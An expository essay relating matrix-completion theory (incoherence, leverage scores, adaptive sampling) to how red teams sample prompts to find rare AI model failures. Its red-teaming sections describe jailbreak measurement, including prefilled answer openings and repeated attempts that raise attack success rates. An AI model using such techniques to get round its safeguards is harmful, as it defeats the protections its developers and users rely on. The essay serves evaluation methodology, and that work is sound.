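# Incoherence and red-team sampling: when a sample of tests can reveal failures concentrated in a few inputs

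## Filling in a table and testing a model by sample

Matrix completion is the mathematical problem of filling in a table of numbers when only some entries are available. Red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI model with inputs chosen to provoke harmful or unintended behaviour. The two subjects developed separately, but both involve inference from a sample, either from a table's observed entries to its missing ones or from a model's behaviour on tested inputs to its behaviour on untested ones.

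Filling in a table from a sample of its entries fails when the table's information is concentrated in a few rows or columns. Mathematicians rule out that case with a condition called incoherence. Testers of AI models similarly worry that a model may misbehave only on a small set of inputs. This is only an analogy, since theorems about tables prove nothing about AI models. But the theorems show what kind of assumption lets a sample represent the whole.

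### Completing a table of film ratings

The usual example is a table of film ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Such a table is called a matrix, and each number in it is an entry. Most entries are missing because nobody watches everything. Netflix, the video streaming company, once released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 users for a public contest, and these covered only a little over 1% of the possible user-film pairs.

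Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, point out that nobody can fill in such a table without further information, since a missing entry could be anything. Here, that information is the common belief that a few factors account for people's tastes. If so, the table has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of patterns whose weighted sums produce every row.

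A table of rank 1 has a single pattern. Suppose that three viewers score three films out of ten, and that each score equals the viewer's generosity multiplied by the film's quality:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Every row is a multiple of Ana's. If we hide four entries and keep Ana's row and everyone's score for film A, the five remaining entries determine the hidden ones. Ben gave film A twice Ana's score, so in a rank-1 table his scores for the other films must also be twice hers, 6 and 4. Carla gave film A three times Ana's score, so her missing scores are 9 and 6.

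Five entries in other positions may not be enough. Suppose we know Ana's and Ben's scores for films A and B, and Carla's 6 for film C. Every viewer and every film appears at least once, but Carla's only known score is for film C, and no one else's score for that film is known. Carla could be three times as generous as Ana and film C worth a 2, or she could be twice as generous and film C worth a 3, since both possibilities fit all five scores.

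*A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) explains the difference with a drawing. Each row and each column gets a dot, and a line joins a row's dot to a column's dot wherever the entry is known. *Stable rank one matrix completion* (2018) proves that, for rank-1 tables without zeros, the known entries fix all the others exactly when the drawing is connected, meaning that you can follow the lines from any dot to any other. Ben's score for film B follows from Ana's scores only because a chain of shared rows and columns joins them.

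For tables of higher rank, mathematicians use the singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of rank-1 layers. Each layer has a list with one number per row, a list with one number per column, and a number for the layer's size. The lists are the left and right singular vectors, each scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, and the size is the singular value. The table above has one layer, with a singular value of 14. Its left singular vector is roughly (0.27, 0.53, 0.80) for Ana, Ben and Carla, and its right singular vector is roughly (0.27, 0.80, 0.53) for the three films. Multiplying 14 by Ben's 0.53 and film B's 0.80 gives back his rating of 6, up to rounding.

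A small sample might suffice because a table of rank r has only r layers. Davenport and Romberg (2016), in *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations*, note that on the order of r(M + N) numbers describe such a table with M rows and N columns, while a general table needs all MN. For a square table with n rows, Candès and Recht give the exact count as (2n − r)r. This is 5 for the small example, the same as the number of entries that sufficed. For a table of rank 10 with a million rows and a million columns, it is about 20 million, compared with a trillion entries in the table.

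Low rank is not enough, however. Candès and Recht give the example of a rank-1 table with a 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. A sample that misses the corner is identical to a sample from an all-zero table, and a random sample of 90% of the entries still misses it a tenth of the time. Chains of known entries do not help either, because a zero in a rank-1 table means that its entire row or column is zero, which leaves no ratio to pass along. The problem is visible in the singular vectors, which put all their weight on one row and one column, whereas in the ratings table every viewer and every film carries some of the weight.

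### How a red-team evaluation works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria. Some testers get an open brief and use their own ingenuity, while others follow a fixed plan. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, compares two ways of spending fifty hours. Fifty testers can each try many kinds of attack for an hour, or five experts can each spend ten hours on a single kind. The first plan covers more ways a model could fail, but the second produces harder attacks, which matter more for a model that already resists the easy ones.

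When testers want a number, they follow a more uniform procedure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it for jailbreaking, which means trying to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Testers take a set of harmful requests and send each one either unchanged or altered, for instance by adding a phrase that tells the model how to begin its answer. A judge then marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of successes.

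Chouldechova and colleagues treat this rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds when the request comes from a stated distribution, the attacker works under stated conditions, and an ideal judge decides. Sometimes testers can state the distribution exactly. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 100,000 requests from one fixed instruction, so anyone with that model and instruction could draw more from the same distribution. A list that experts wrote by hand has no such procedure for drawing more requests, so it is much harder to say what the list is a sample of.

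The judge's errors are a second source of difficulty, and they matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 1 request in 1,000, and the judge catches every real failure but also flags 1% of harmless replies. The reported failure rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about ten of every eleven flagged replies are harmless. Someone has to reread the flagged replies before the reported rate is of much use.

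Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates that if a request succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 392 times and counts the best result succeeds about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found the effect in practice with Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. They sent plain requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies more random, and reached a success rate of 83%.

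Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model. Kaur also says that a test supports conclusions about deployment only if it is large enough to separate a real difference from noise, its inputs represent those of actual use, and good results reflect something general about the model rather than familiarity with the particular prompts.

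In their theorem about tables, Candès and Recht assume that the observed entries lie at uniformly random positions, so their sample represents the table by construction. They also assume that the table has low rank, which lets them infer the missing entries from the observed ones. A red team has to establish both that its sample is representative and that its results tell it something about the inputs it didn't test.

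### Failure regions and three kinds of rarity

The software-testing paper *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) uses "failure region" to mean a cluster of inputs that make a program fail. For an AI model, the term can cover all inputs on which the model misbehaves, clustered or not. The region's mass, ε, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls inside it.

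*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) recounts an earlier classification of failure regions by shape into blocks, narrow strips, and points, where points are single inputs or very small patches scattered over the whole range. The researchers who proposed it believed blocks and strips to be more common, which would help testers because a block is hard to miss. But they were studying conventional programs, and it is unclear how far this applies to prompts, for which "nearby" has no obvious meaning. A localised failure is hard to find by sampling because its region has very little probability mass under the test distribution and the inputs around it look normal.

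A language model can reply differently each time it is given the same prompt, so Jones and colleagues work with a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They found many prompts whose elicitation probability was above zero but below 1%, including prompts that the model nearly always refused.

A failure that appears in one reply in a million, when each prompt gets one reply, can be rare in different ways. It is concentrated if one prompt in a million produces harm every time and the others never do, and diffuse if every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm on each reply. A tester who keeps drawing new prompts and takes a single reply to each cannot distinguish the two, because each draw has the same chance of harm in both cases. Sampling one prompt repeatedly can distinguish them. A million replies to an ordinary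 prompt would have about a 63% chance of including at least one harmful reply if the failure is diffuse, but would include none if it is concentrated in some other prompt.

Real models probably show a mixture. Jones and colleagues report that much of the risk in deployment comes from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, but that low probabilities can also add up over many prompts. They measure the first effect as the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, and the second as the chance of at least one failure in a given number of prompts.

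A failure may also be rare in testing but common in use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most testing takes place in English. An English test set would almost never reveal a failure that appears only in Portuguese, even if it were common in Brazil. Adding prompts from the same source would not help, so testers need a better source. OpenAI describes one in *Deployment Simulation*. Its staff take recent conversations with an older model, replace the model's reply with one from the new model, and count the failures. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this gave better estimates of misbehaviour after release than adversarially selected conversations did in four releases of the GPT-5 series. The method corrects a mismatch between testing and use, but it does little to reveal a concentrated failure if no recent conversation contains an input that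 triggers it.

A one-in-a-million failure matters when a model has many users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion users a week. If each sent a single message, the failure would occur about 1,200 times a week. But actual use is far heavier, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, which would have meant about 2,500 such failures daily. Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, according to Jones and colleagues. A set of 1,000 prompts from the same traffic would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of triggering the failure at all. Whether 2,500 failures a day are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does, and even one may be too many if the harm is among the gravest.

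### Detecting, estimating and locating failures

Testers also have different goals. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for testing autonomous systems without examining their inner workings. It distinguishes falsification, which means finding any input that makes the system fail, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. For AI models, testers can usefully separate detection, estimation and location. Detection means finding one failing input. Estimation means estimating the probability of drawing a failing input from a stated distribution or, where replies to the same input vary, the average probability that an input elicits the failure. Location means identifying which inputs fail, or which feature of the input (the trigger) causes the failure.

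Testers can detect a failure, estimate the failure rate or locate the failing inputs without achieving the other two. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. A red team that finds one working jailbreak after a long search has detected a failure, but it cannot estimate a failure rate from that search because it did not choose its prompts at random. A random sample with 3 failures in 10,000 prompts gives a rate of about 0.03%, but the testers may still not know what the three prompts have in common. Developers need to locate the whole failing region to repair it, because blocking only the prompt that the red team found leaves the rest of the region unchanged.

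Matrix completion is more ambitious than detection because it tries to recover every entry in the table, while a tester may only want to detect a failure. But when the table contains a single 1, detection is no easier than completion. Finding the 1 reveals the whole table, and a tester who misses it learns only that it isn't in the positions already checked.

The question for red-teaming is whether test results can reveal that a model fails on a set of inputs with tiny mass when all the results come from outside that set. Testers could keep testing until an input lands inside the set, which requires no assumption about the model but takes luck or a great many tests. Results from outside are informative only if something ties the model's behaviour on the failing inputs to its behaviour on the others, as rank 1 ties Ben's scores to Ana's. Even a tie as strict as rank 1 didn't help in the table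 of zeros, because all the weight lay on rows and columns that a sample was likely to miss.

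## The incoherence condition and why recovery fails without it

Sampling fails on a table with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere because all the table's weight lies in one row and one column. The incoherence condition rules out such tables by limiting how much of a table's structure can depend on any one row or column.

### Leverage scores and μ0

In a table with n rows, n columns and rank r, a row's leverage score is the sum of the squares of its entries in the r left singular vectors. The squares within each vector add up to 1, so the row scores add up to r and average r/n. Column scores are calculated in the same way from the right singular vectors.

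The incoherence parameter μ0 limits how far any score can rise above the average. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, define a square table as incoherent with parameter μ0 if

‖P_U e_i‖² ≤ μ0 r/n for every row i, and ‖P_V e_j‖² ≤ μ0 r/n for every column j.

Here e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. P_U is the projection onto the column space, the set of all weighted sums of the table's columns, and P_V is the corresponding projection for rows. The squared length of P_U e_i is the leverage score of row i. The condition requires that no row or column have a leverage score more than μ0 times the average. The smallest μ0 that satisfies this is 1 when all the scores are equal, and it reaches its maximum of n/r when some row or column has a score of 1.

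In the small ratings table, the leverage scores of Ana, Ben and Carla are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. Carla's score is about 0.64 and the average is 0.33, so μ0 is about 1.9, out of a possible 3. Film B has the same score as Carla.

μ0 can vary more in larger tables. In a 1,000 by 1,000 table of ones, every row and column has a score of 1/1,000, so μ0 is 1. If the table has only one non-zero cell, that cell's row and column each have a score of 1 and all the others have 0, so μ0 is 1,000. If the table has ones in a 100 by 100 block and zeros everywhere else, each row of the block has a score of 1/100, so μ0 is 10.

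Both rows and columns have to meet the limit. Candès and Recht give the example of a table with a full first row and zeros everywhere else. Its columns may have equal scores, but the first row has a score of 1, and nobody can fill in that row without seeing nearly all of it.

The definition does not use the singular values, so a faint pattern counts as much as a strong one. Suppose we change one cell in the table of ones from 1 to 1.01. The table now has rank 2, and subtracting any other column from the changed one leaves a list that is non-zero in only one row. That row has a leverage score of 1, so μ0 rises from 1 to 500, the maximum for a table of this size and rank. By analogy, a model that behaves normally on every input but one would be close to the worst case, even if it looked ordinary on average.

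### A table with one non-zero cell

In a 1,000 by 1,000 table with a single non-zero cell, a random sample of 10% of the cells misses that cell 90% of the time. We then see 100,000 zeros, which also fit an all-zero table or a table with any non-zero value in any one of the 900,000 unobserved cells. No algorithm can distinguish these tables, because it receives the same data in every case.

Knowing the rank hardly helps, because even if we were certain it was 1, we could conclude only that some unobserved cell was non-zero, not which one or how large its entry was. Without that knowledge, someone who initially thought an all-zero table and a table with one non-zero cell equally likely would still put the chance of a non-zero cell at about 47% after seeing the zeros.

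The chance of finding the cell equals the share of cells observed, so a 95% chance requires 950,000 observations. Recovery fails here because the table has only one non-zero cell. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) also describes a failure caused by the sample: if all the observed entries are in the top half of a table, the bottom half generally cannot be predicted. Random sampling prevents that failure, but it does not help with a single non-zero cell.

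### Recovery by nuclear-norm minimisation

When the table is incoherent, the natural way to fill it in is to find the lowest-rank table that agrees with the observed entries. This is computationally intractable in general, and Candès and Tao note that no known algorithm can do it in practical time once a table has about ten rows.

Candès and Recht instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, whereas the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The nuclear norm is easier to minimise because it is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a point that is lowest only in its own neighbourhood. In a 2 by 2 table with three known entries, all equal to 1, filling the gap with another 1 gives singular values of 2 and 0, with a sum of 2. Filling it with 0 gives a sum of about 2.24, and filling it with 2 gives a sum of 3. Minimising the nuclear norm selects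 1, which also gives the table rank 1.

The replacement does not always work. Suppose the top row is 1 and 2, and the bottom row is 2 and an unknown number. The table has rank 1 only if the missing entry is 4, and the singular values then add up to 5. But an entry of 1 gives singular values of 3 and 1, which add up to only 4, so the method returns 1 instead of the correct entry, which is the largest in the table.

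Candès and Recht proved that such errors are rare in large incoherent tables with random samples. Their method recovers every entry exactly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the table grows, if the sample contains at least

C μ0 n^1.2 r log n

entries. C is a constant that they do not specify, and the logarithm is the natural one. This version of the theorem applies only when μ0 r is at most n^0.2, or about 4 for a table with 1,000 rows. They also prove a version for higher ranks, which requires more entries.

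Candès and Tao reduced the count to C μ² n r log⁶ n, and to C μ⁴ n log² n when the rank stays below a fixed limit. Here μ belongs to a stricter condition that they call strong incoherence. Both counts grow more slowly than the earlier one because n^0.2 eventually exceeds any power of log n. But if we ignore the constants and the incoherence parameters, the second count falls below the earlier one only at about 330,000 rows.

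Theorems of this kind describe how the required sample grows but rarely give a usable number for a particular table. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) gave a much shorter proof with an explicit constant of 32. For a perfectly incoherent 1,000 by 1,000 table of rank 1, its formula requires at least 3.7 million entries, which is more than the one million in the table.

### Where the proof uses incoherence

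The method returns the true table if every other table with the same observed entries has a larger nuclear norm. The hardest alterations to rule out are those that reuse the table's own row or column patterns, because they need not add any new singular values. Making the one non-zero cell larger is one example. A proof has to show that the sample picks up each of these alterations roughly in proportion to the number of cells observed.

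Recht bounds how much of such an alteration can depend on any one cell. In a square table the bound, as a squared length, is 2μ0 r/n. When μ0 is small, what the sample captures of an alteration is a sum of many small, independent contributions, and the noncommutative Bernstein inequality shows that such a sum is unlikely to be far from its expected value. When the table has only one non-zero cell, an entire alteration can lie in that cell. The averaging argument then fails because the sample contains either all of the alteration or none of it.

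The rest of the proof constructs a "dual certificate", an auxiliary table with non-zero entries only at observed positions. If a dual certificate exists, the true table is the unique solution. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, build it with David Gross's golfing scheme. They divide the sample into about log n batches and use each batch to halve the remaining error. Each batch must be large enough for the averaging argument, so the required sample size grows by an extra factor of log n.

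### A lower bound for every method

A better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on μ0. Every algorithm also needs a minimum number of entries. A 1,000 by 1,000 table of rank 1 depends on 1,999 free numbers, so no method can recover it from fewer entries. Random samples must be larger because they land in some rows repeatedly before reaching others. As Recht points out, reaching every row and column with high probability requires about n log n entries, or about 6,900 here.

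Candès and Tao derive a lower bound from this. They consider a table in which each row repeats a single number, unrelated to the numbers in the other rows. If the sample contains no entry from a row, that row's number could be anything in the allowed range. If each cell is sampled independently with probability p, a given row of n cells is missed entirely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a method to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ on every such table, that probability must be at most about 2δ/n, because any of the n rows could be missed.

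Concentration makes it easier to miss a row. For a general rank and μ0, Candès and Tao place r square blocks along the table's diagonal, each with n/(μ0 r) rows, and fill the rest with zeros. A row that passes through a block now has only n/(μ0 r) informative cells, so the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p) raised to that smaller power. Requiring this chance to be at most 2δ/n gives their condition:

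−log(1 − m/n²) ≥ (μ0 r/n) log(n/2δ),

where m is the expected number of observed entries. When the right-hand side is small, m has to be at least about μ0 n r log(n/2δ), so the necessary sample grows in proportion to μ0.

For n = 1,000, r = 1 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 9,200 entries when μ0 is 1, about 88,000 when μ0 is 10, and about 602,000 (60% of the table) when μ0 is 100.

The original argument needs repair. If all the cells in a block share one unknown value, seeing any of them reveals it, so each row must contain some information that the other rows don't reveal. *Optimal Matrix Completion* (Hariri, 2026) adds this by giving each row a random sign. In the case with μ0 = 10, the table has 1,000 rows, 900 columns of zeros, and 100 columns of entries that all have the same size. Each row's nonzero entries are all positive or all negative, with equal probability. With 88,000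 observed entries, the chance of seeing none of a given row's nonzero entries is about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of this happening for at least one row is about 9.5%. A guess at the missing sign is wrong half the time, so any method fails about 5% of the time. With only 10,000 observed entries, the sample would miss about 366 rows, but it would usually reach every row if the nonzero entries were spread over all the columns.

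Hariri also found that the theorem as Candès and Tao state it is too strong. It claims that there are pairs of different tables whose observed entries match with probability at least δ. In a 4 by 4 counterexample with each cell observed a quarter of the time, any two different tables that meet the incoherence condition differ in at least four cells. The sample misses four given cells only 32% of the time, but the theorem implies that some pair would match at least 40% of the time. The lower bound still holds because the table that the sample fails to exclude can depend on which row the sample missed. Hariri's corrected version applies to every method, including randomized ones, though with a smaller constant.

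For a table with one non-zero cell, the direct calculation is more informative than either version. The lower bound concerns the hardest tables for a given μ0. At μ0 = 1,000, these tables have a whole column of unknown signs, and finding all the signs takes even more entries than finding one cell.

### The joint condition is unnecessary

Most of the early theorems also relied on a condition called joint incoherence, with parameter μ1. It limits the largest entry of UVᵀ, the table obtained by setting every singular value to 1. Roughly, it requires the row patterns and column patterns not to line up with each other.

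Chen (2013), in *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion*, calls this requirement unintuitive and shows that it excludes reasonable tables. Suppose a table compares 900 objects with one another and has a 1 wherever two objects belong to the same group. If there are r groups of equal size, the leverage scores are all equal and μ0 is 1, but μ1 is r because the row and column patterns are identical. The earlier theorems therefore required a sample that grew with r², even though the number of free parameters grows only in proportion to r.

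Chen proved that nuclear-norm minimisation succeeds with the limit on leverage scores alone. In simulations with the 900 by 900 table, the share of entries needed for accurate recovery in at least 19 of 20 trials grew in proportion to r, as Chen's theorem predicts. Hariri then used several AI models to develop a proof that removes one of the two remaining logarithms, so the required sample now grows at the same rate as the lower bound. The proof has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

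| Result | Sufficient entries, up to a constant | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht | μ0 n^1.2 r log n, for small ranks | Leverage scores |
| Candès and Tao | μ² n r log⁶ n | Strong incoherence |
| Recht | max(μ0, μ1) n r log² n | Leverage scores and joint incoherence |
| Chen | μ0 n r log² n | Leverage scores |
| Hariri | μ0 n r log n | Leverage scores |

Hariri's constant is 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, so the guarantee applies only to tables with more than eight trillion rows. It establishes how fast the required number of entries grows, but not how many entries a table of ordinary size needs.

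Joint incoherence does matter in a related problem, where every entry of a table is visible and the task is to separate a low-rank part from scattered anomalous entries. Chen shows that an efficient method that worked without the condition would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can do this when the group is small enough. Separating the table is therefore hard because of the computation required, whereas a sample that misses a row lacks the information needed to recover it.

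### Why the sample cannot confirm incoherence

The theorems assume that the table is incoherent. Someone with only a sample can't compute the table's singular vectors to check this, because they depend on all the entries, including the missing ones.

Completing the table first and then calculating μ0 from the result can give the wrong value. Suppose we do this with a 10% sample from the table of ones in which one cell is 1.01. Nine times out of ten, the sample misses that cell, so the completed table is all ones. Its μ0 is 1, which makes it incoherent, but the μ0 of the original table is 500. A sample that includes such an unusual cell can count against incoherence, but a sample without one is only weak evidence for it.

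Someone who knew that the rank was 1 could exclude the altered table, which has rank 2. However, the rank is usually an assumption too, and the observed entries only give a lower bound on it. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries*, discuss the common suggestion of trying several ranks. They point out that two attempts may produce different tables that both fit the sample, and they found no rigorous treatment of how to choose between them.

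Holding back some observed entries to test the completion helps detect widespread errors, but not errors concentrated in a few cells. A test on 1,000 held-back entries will almost certainly reveal an error if the completion is wrong in 1% of cells, but if it is wrong in only one cell out of a million, the test has a one in a thousand chance of including that cell.

Kelner, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Matrix Completion in Almost-Verification Time* that low rank alone, without incoherence, is enough to complete 99% of the rows and columns from a sample not much larger than the number of free parameters. A low-rank table can have only a few large isolated entries, so they can spoil only a small part of the result. But the method may not identify which rows and columns it has completed correctly, and recovering the rest requires a further assumption about the table.

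Kelner and colleagues also question whether incoherence is the best such assumption. It limits each row's leverage score separately, so a small group of rows can still contain all the nonzero entries. In a table with 1,000 rows, rank 10 and a μ0 of 10, each score can be as high as 0.1, so 100 rows could contain them all. They propose a condition called subspace regularity, which excludes patterns that lie almost entirely within a small fraction of the rows but, like incoherence, is an assumption about entries that nobody has seen.

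The justification therefore has to come from knowledge of how the table arose. Candès and Recht show that if the singular vectors are random and the rank exceeds log n, μ0 stays below a fixed constant with high probability. In that sense most low-rank tables are incoherent, but the result is relevant to a real table only if something like a random process produced it. A red team has a similar problem, though only by analogy. A sample without failures is consistent with a model that never fails and usually also with one that fails on a few inputs, so the testers need some other reason to believe that failures are not concentrated.

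All of this concerns passive sampling, in which the choice of entries does not depend on the values already observed. According to *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025), adaptive methods can relax the incoherence condition.

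## Recovering concentrated matrices by choosing which entries to observe

Theorems about completing tables need incoherence because they assume uniform sampling. A 1,000 by 1,000 table with a single non-zero cell is nearly impossible to complete from a uniform sample, but easy to complete if we know where that cell is and observe it. *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably* (Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2013) proves that we can recover any low-rank table, however concentrated it is, if we match the chance of observing each entry to the table's leverage scores.

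### Sampling in proportion to leverage scores

Let a_i be the leverage score of row i and b_j the leverage score of column j. For a table with n rows, n columns and rank r, Chen and colleagues prove that nuclear-norm minimisation almost certainly recovers every entry if we observe each one independently with a probability of at least

min{C (a_i + b_j) log²(2n), 1}.

C is an unspecified constant. Every probability must also be at least n⁻¹⁰, a minimum that is negligible for a large table. An entry is more likely to be in the sample if more of the table's structure depends on its row or column.

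The total doesn't depend on μ0 because the expected sample size is the sum of the probabilities, and the scores have a fixed sum. The row scores sum to r, and each row has n entries, so the rows contribute nr to the sum of a_i + b_j. The columns contribute another nr. Concentration changes which entries we need to observe, but the expected sample is at most about 2C nr log²(2n) entries whether the scores are equal or all the weight is on one row.

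A uniform sampler can't make use of this. If all we know is that no score exceeds μ0 r/n, any entry might need a probability of 2Cμ0 r log²(2n)/n, so we have to give every entry that probability. Not knowing where the table's structure is therefore makes the total μ0 times as large, and even the optimal rate that Hariri proved contains this factor.

In the table with one non-zero cell, the formula gives a probability of 1 to the 1,999 entries in that cell's row and column, and a probability near 0 to the rest. Those 1,999 entries determine the whole table if its rank is 1.

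### Why other sampling schemes fall short

Chen and colleagues also prove that their formula is close to necessary when the sampler observes each entry independently and the probabilities are location-invariant. Location-invariant means that identical rows have identical probabilities, and so do identical columns. Uniform sampling is location-invariant, as is sampling each entry in proportion to its size or its squared size.

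For a wide range of limits on the leverage scores, they construct a table of rank 2 or more that is hard for any such scheme. Suppose that even one entry has a probability of at most

¼ (a_i + b_j) log(n/2),

where a_i and b_j are now the limits on the scores. Then, with probability at least 1/n, infinitely many other tables within the same limits agree with every observed entry, and no method can tell which is the true one. With a somewhat lower threshold, this happens at least a quarter of the time. For a target failure rate of 1/n, the necessary and sufficient probabilities differ by one logarithm and a constant.

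The proof uses a table with constant blocks along its diagonal, much like the one in Candès and Tao's lower bound. All the rows that pass through a block are identical. By location invariance, if one entry has a low probability of being sampled, so does every entry in a group, with the same probability, and the sample may miss every entry in one row's part of that group.

Location invariance is a real restriction. In a 1,000 by 1,000 table of ones, all the rows are identical, so a location-invariant scheme must sample uniformly. But someone who knows that the rank is 1 can observe one complete row and one complete column, 1,999 entries in total, and calculate the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has several restrictions of this kind. The theorem rules out many natural schemes, but not those that observe whole rows or columns or choose entries based on earlier observations.

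### Estimating the scores from a first sample

We can't calculate the leverage scores before completing the table, so Chen and colleagues suggest using part of the budget for a uniform sample to estimate them. They set the unobserved entries to zero, find the closest table of rank r, and calculate that table's leverage scores. They use the rest of the budget to observe entries chosen in proportion to these estimates, then complete the table by applying nuclear-norm minimisation to both samples.

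The experiments tested this method on 500 by 500 tables of rank 5. Each was a random table with row i and column i multiplied by i^(−α), so a larger α concentrates more weight in the first few rows and columns. At α = 0.7, the multiplier for the first row is about 77 times the multiplier for the last. The method passed if it recovered the table to within 1% in at least 95% of trials.

With the true leverage scores, this took roughly 10 n log n entries at every value of α, or about 31,000 of the 250,000. With estimated scores, it took almost the same number up to α = 0.7. Uniform sampling needed many more at high α, and so did two-phase methods that aimed at large entries instead of high leverage scores. Using about two-thirds of the budget for the uniform sample worked best, but even a 90%–10% split was clearly better than uniform sampling alone.

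Chen and colleagues had no proof that two-phase sampling outperforms one-phase sampling. Eftekhari, Wakin and Ward (2018), in *MC²*, proved that it does for some moderately concentrated tables. They estimate a row's leverage score from the row's share of the total squared size of the observed entries. The method needs fewer observed entries because it relies only on rough estimates of the largest scores, which take fewer observations than completing the table.

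Suppose a table of rank 1 has a million rows and a million columns, a μ0 of 1,000, and leverage scores that fall off quickly after the largest. If we ignore constants, the theorem's bound is about 190 million entries, compared with about 190 billion for uniform sampling. However, the theorem requires us to know in advance how quickly the scores fall off so that we can choose the size of the first sample.

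Whether the method works depends on what the first sample contains. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 table is all zeros except for a 100 by 100 block of ones. A uniform sample of 10,000 entries includes about 100 of the ones, in about 63 of the block's 100 rows, so the second sample can concentrate on the right part of the table. But if the table has only one non-zero cell, a first sample of the same size misses it 99% of the time. The estimates are then based only on zeros and don't show where to take the second sample.

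A larger budget doesn't change this. With 200,000 entries split equally, the first sample includes the cell 10% of the time. When it doesn't, the second sample has a one in nine chance of including it from the remaining 900,000 entries. The overall chance is 20%, the same as for a single uniform sample of 200,000. Eftekhari and colleagues write that for such tables "nothing can be done without more prior information".

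Faint patterns are also hard to detect, even when the first sample includes them. In the table of ones with a single cell of 1.01, that cell's row has a leverage score of 1. But the cell adds only 0.02 to its row's sum of squares, and a 10% sample contains about 100 entries from each row, give or take ten. Eftekhari and colleagues' estimate can't distinguish so small a difference from the random variation between rows. Their theorem requires a larger sample for fainter patterns. The required sample grows with the fourth power of the ratio between the largest and smallest non-zero singular values, and that ratio is about 100,000 here. They suspect that the fourth power overstates the sample needed.

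### Testing one column at a time

We can avoid the circularity when every pattern in the table is spread over many rows. Chen and colleagues show that a few randomly chosen rows then contain all the patterns, so observing those rows in full lets us calculate every column's leverage score exactly. To recover the rest of the table, we can use these scores to choose which other entries to observe.

Krishnamurthy and Singh (2013), in *Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Completion via Adaptive Sampling*, use the same kind of table but never calculate leverage scores. They keep a collection of fully observed columns, which is empty at the start, and go through the table as follows:

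1. Choose a small random set of rows.
2. Observe the next column in those rows only.
3. If the observed entries are not a weighted sum of the corresponding entries in the collection, observe the whole column, add it to the collection, and choose a new set of rows.
4. If they are, use the same weights to fill in the rest of the column, and move on with the same set of rows.

In the small ratings table, suppose we have observed film A's scores of 1, 2 and 3 and then test the other films on Ana and Ben. Films B and C both pass because their scores are multiples of film A's, and we fill in Carla's scores correctly.

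A column that is a weighted sum of the collection always passes the test, but a column with a new pattern can also pass if the pattern doesn't show in the chosen rows. Suppose film D had scores of 1, 2 and 9. It matches film A on Ana and Ben, so we would wrongly fill in 3 for Carla. Film D differs from film A in only one row, which is why the method needs each new pattern to be spread over many rows.

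A table of rank r can supply at most r new patterns, so we observe at most r columns in full. With d rows, n columns and m test entries per column, we observe at most dr + nm entries in total. Krishnamurthy and Singh later proved, in *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation* (2014), that m needs to grow only in proportion to μ0 r log² r, regardless of the table's size. Here μ0 now limits only the row scores. But the constant is large. For rank 2, perfectly even row scores and a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 2,900 test entries per column, so the guarantee is useful only for tables with many more rows than that.

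Krishnamurthy and Singh's method places no limit on the columns' leverage scores. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 table is all zeros except for one column of random 1s and −1s. That column has a leverage score of 1, and a uniform sampler would have to observe nearly the whole table to get every sign right. The method needs only one test entry per column here, because every entry in the unusual column is non-zero. It observes one entry in each of the 999 zero columns and all 1,000 entries in the unusual one, for a total of 1,999.

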